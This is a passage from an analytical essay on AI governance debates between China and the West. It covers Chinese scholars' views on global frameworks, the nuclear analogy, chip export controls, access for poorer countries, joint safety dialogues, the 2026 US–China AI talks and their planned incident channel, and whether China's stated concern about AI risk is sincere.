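Xue accepts the usual argument that the UN's wide membership gives it legitimacy. He says a country that refused to carry out a UN measure would face moral condemnation. That is a much weaker penalty than a European fine and would probably not worry the Trump administration.

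Dong is further from the official line. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later, in the state newspaper China Daily, Dong called consensus on a unified framework "neither achievable nor necessary". Dong would prefer "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries use different systems of rules side by side and learn from the results. This would leave room for both the European law and light American regulation. This approach works less well for loss of control, where one country's failed experiment could hurt everyone.

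People also disagree about whether to treat AI like nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison thought nuclear arms control held lessons for stopping an AI arms race, and in July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue against the comparison in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025).

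Su and Jia think AI has more in common with solar power than with nuclear technology, which came out of a few secret laboratories and has limited uses. AI depends heavily on open research and becomes valuable by spreading through the economy. They also think the risks differ. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know where all of it is. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can predict what the danger will be or where it will appear, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance" (共同无知). They conclude that nuclear-style control would restrict open-source work and widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and might still miss the serious risks.

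They also object to comparing the United States and China to the Cold War rivals. The American and Soviet blocs had almost no economic ties, and the comparison understates how much other countries now matter.

This seems right about most AI, but less so about training the most capable models. Xue thinks perhaps only China and the United States have the resources for that, and inspectors could keep track of a small number of very large computing sites. Su and Jia come close to this idea when they suggest controlling the components that let the technology spread, rather than the finished products. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, and international controls on them could look a lot like the American export controls that China opposes.

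### Do export controls make AI safer?

Zhang accuses some Western countries of using technology blockades to contain others, and says this adds to uncertainty and security risks in AI worldwide. Blockades could plausibly have this effect. For example, a company short of chips might use less of its computing power for safety tests, and governments fighting over technology may be less willing to tell each other about accidents.

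The Western safety argument for controls is that slowing China down gives the leading companies time to make their models safe before a rival catches up. Some researchers who fear loss of control find this persuasive, while others think the controls make both countries race harder. The argument only works if the leading companies use the extra time for safety. If Trump leaves American regulation where it is, whether they do so will be mostly up to them.

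Zhang's claim also has a problem, because having fewer chips should delay dangerous models in China, whatever else the controls do. It is hard to say whether that benefit outweighs the damage to trust. The EU's AI Act doesn't address the question, although the Netherlands restricts exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China.

### Does poorer states' access to AI belong in safety policy?

In the Initiative, China treats a country's lack of AI capacity as a danger in itself. Xue supports wider access, but his reasons are mainly about development. He thinks countries that can't build the largest models can still find new uses for them. His interviewer mentioned an Ethiopian representative who found Chinese AI particularly useful because it supported Amharic.

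Xue openly says that China would benefit, because Chinese companies could build infrastructure and set up AI systems abroad, then bring home what they learned from new applications. Lack of access isn't one of his three categories of risk, so even he may see it more as a matter of fairness and growth than of safety.

Western researchers worried about loss of control usually treat access as a separate subject, and some see wide access to powerful models as a danger. The US government wants other countries to have AI, preferably American AI, and its 2025 action plan promotes exports to allies, mainly for trade and influence. The EU's law focuses on protecting people in Europe.

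Chinese scholars have also studied the dangers of wide access. In March 2026 CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (roughly, "Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"), a collection of essays about terrorists and criminal gangs. It grew out of talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One question in the introduction is how to prevent misuse without holding back innovation. This is difficult for a country that promotes open-source AI, because a hospital and a criminal gang can download the same model.

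### Where China and the West agree

In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, along with the United States, the EU and more than twenty other countries. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, but the declaration created no obligations. China had raised similar concerns that July, when its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI.

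Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes to test models. China instead chose a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to CISS, Fu Ying explained in Paris that this allowed the many Chinese ministries, institutes and companies working on safety to take part. Singer and colleagues add that it saves the government from having to choose among them. The association's leading figures include Fu, Xue and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Singer and colleagues find its claim of government support credible but call the exact relationship unclear, so a foreign partner can't easily tell whether it speaks for Beijing.

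Scientists have gone further than governments. Yao, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. The group held its fifth meeting in London on 17–19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the participants warned in a joint statement that non-state actors with limited technical skills might within a year have some of a state's cyber-attack abilities. They called on countries to work together against AI-enabled cyber attacks and biological misuse. Governments may find these dangers, which come from people using AI, easier to discuss than machines escaping control.

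On 30 April Xue joined Max Tegmark of MIT at a public meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders organised. Chinese and American scholars warned there of existential risks from AI, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

There is also some agreement with Europe. Holger Hoos, who heads a European AI association, told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in August 2026 that Europe agreed in principle with China's emphasis on safe AI under human control (*国际人工智能联合会议闭幕*, 2026). He was unlikely to list the disagreements on state television.

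### The US–China talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. In a Foreign Policy essay, published in Chinese as *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), Xiao Qian of CISS noted that the two countries had last held official AI talks in May 2024, under Joe Biden. Xiao thought regular talks could reduce shared risks without ending the rivalry.

The first meeting took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments did not sign a formal AI agreement. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said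 the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

The White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the AI Dialogue. American researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. So the American name doesn't mean that the talks are only about extreme risks.

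The agenda does seem to include them. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This is more than Trump's remarks about regulation suggested. But a week later the November round had not yet taken place, and there was no public information about who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the round took place before the end of the month.

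### Is China's concern sincere?

One reading is that Chinese concern about frontier AI is real and growing. MIRI, an American research institute that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, has collected Chinese statements that support this reading. In one, from April 2025, Xiao called for the two countries to build trust and "address the existential risks of AI". Xiao also cites the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, who have recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for evidence of Chinese concern.

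Xue's interview is better evidence than most of these statements because he was speaking to Chinese readers in the Party's own newspaper. He would have had little reason to raise the concern there if it were meant only for foreign audiences. Even so, much of the evidence comes from a small circle. Xue, Fu and Yao are leading figures in the safety association, and Yao and Xue also appear at the joint events with Western scientists. Because they work together, their statements are weaker evidence than the same number from people who don't.

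The other reading is that talk of AI risk serves China's diplomacy and its access to technology. The evidence for this is mostly what China stands to gain. The Initiative combines safety with opposition to technological barriers, Zhang Xin describes blockades as a security risk, and Xue expects new business for Chinese companies. The first AI talks with Washington were also part of trade negotiations, where China has other demands.

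But a government can benefit from a concern it sincerely holds. American motives are mixed too. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials argue the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The scholars probably mean what they say. The Chinese government's sincerity is harder to judge, because it has given up very little by joining declarations and dialogues. The incident channel could provide better evidence. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, telling Washington would be embarrassing and might reveal what the model could do. A government that only wanted diplomatic credit, whether Chinese or American, would probably keep quiet about such an incident.
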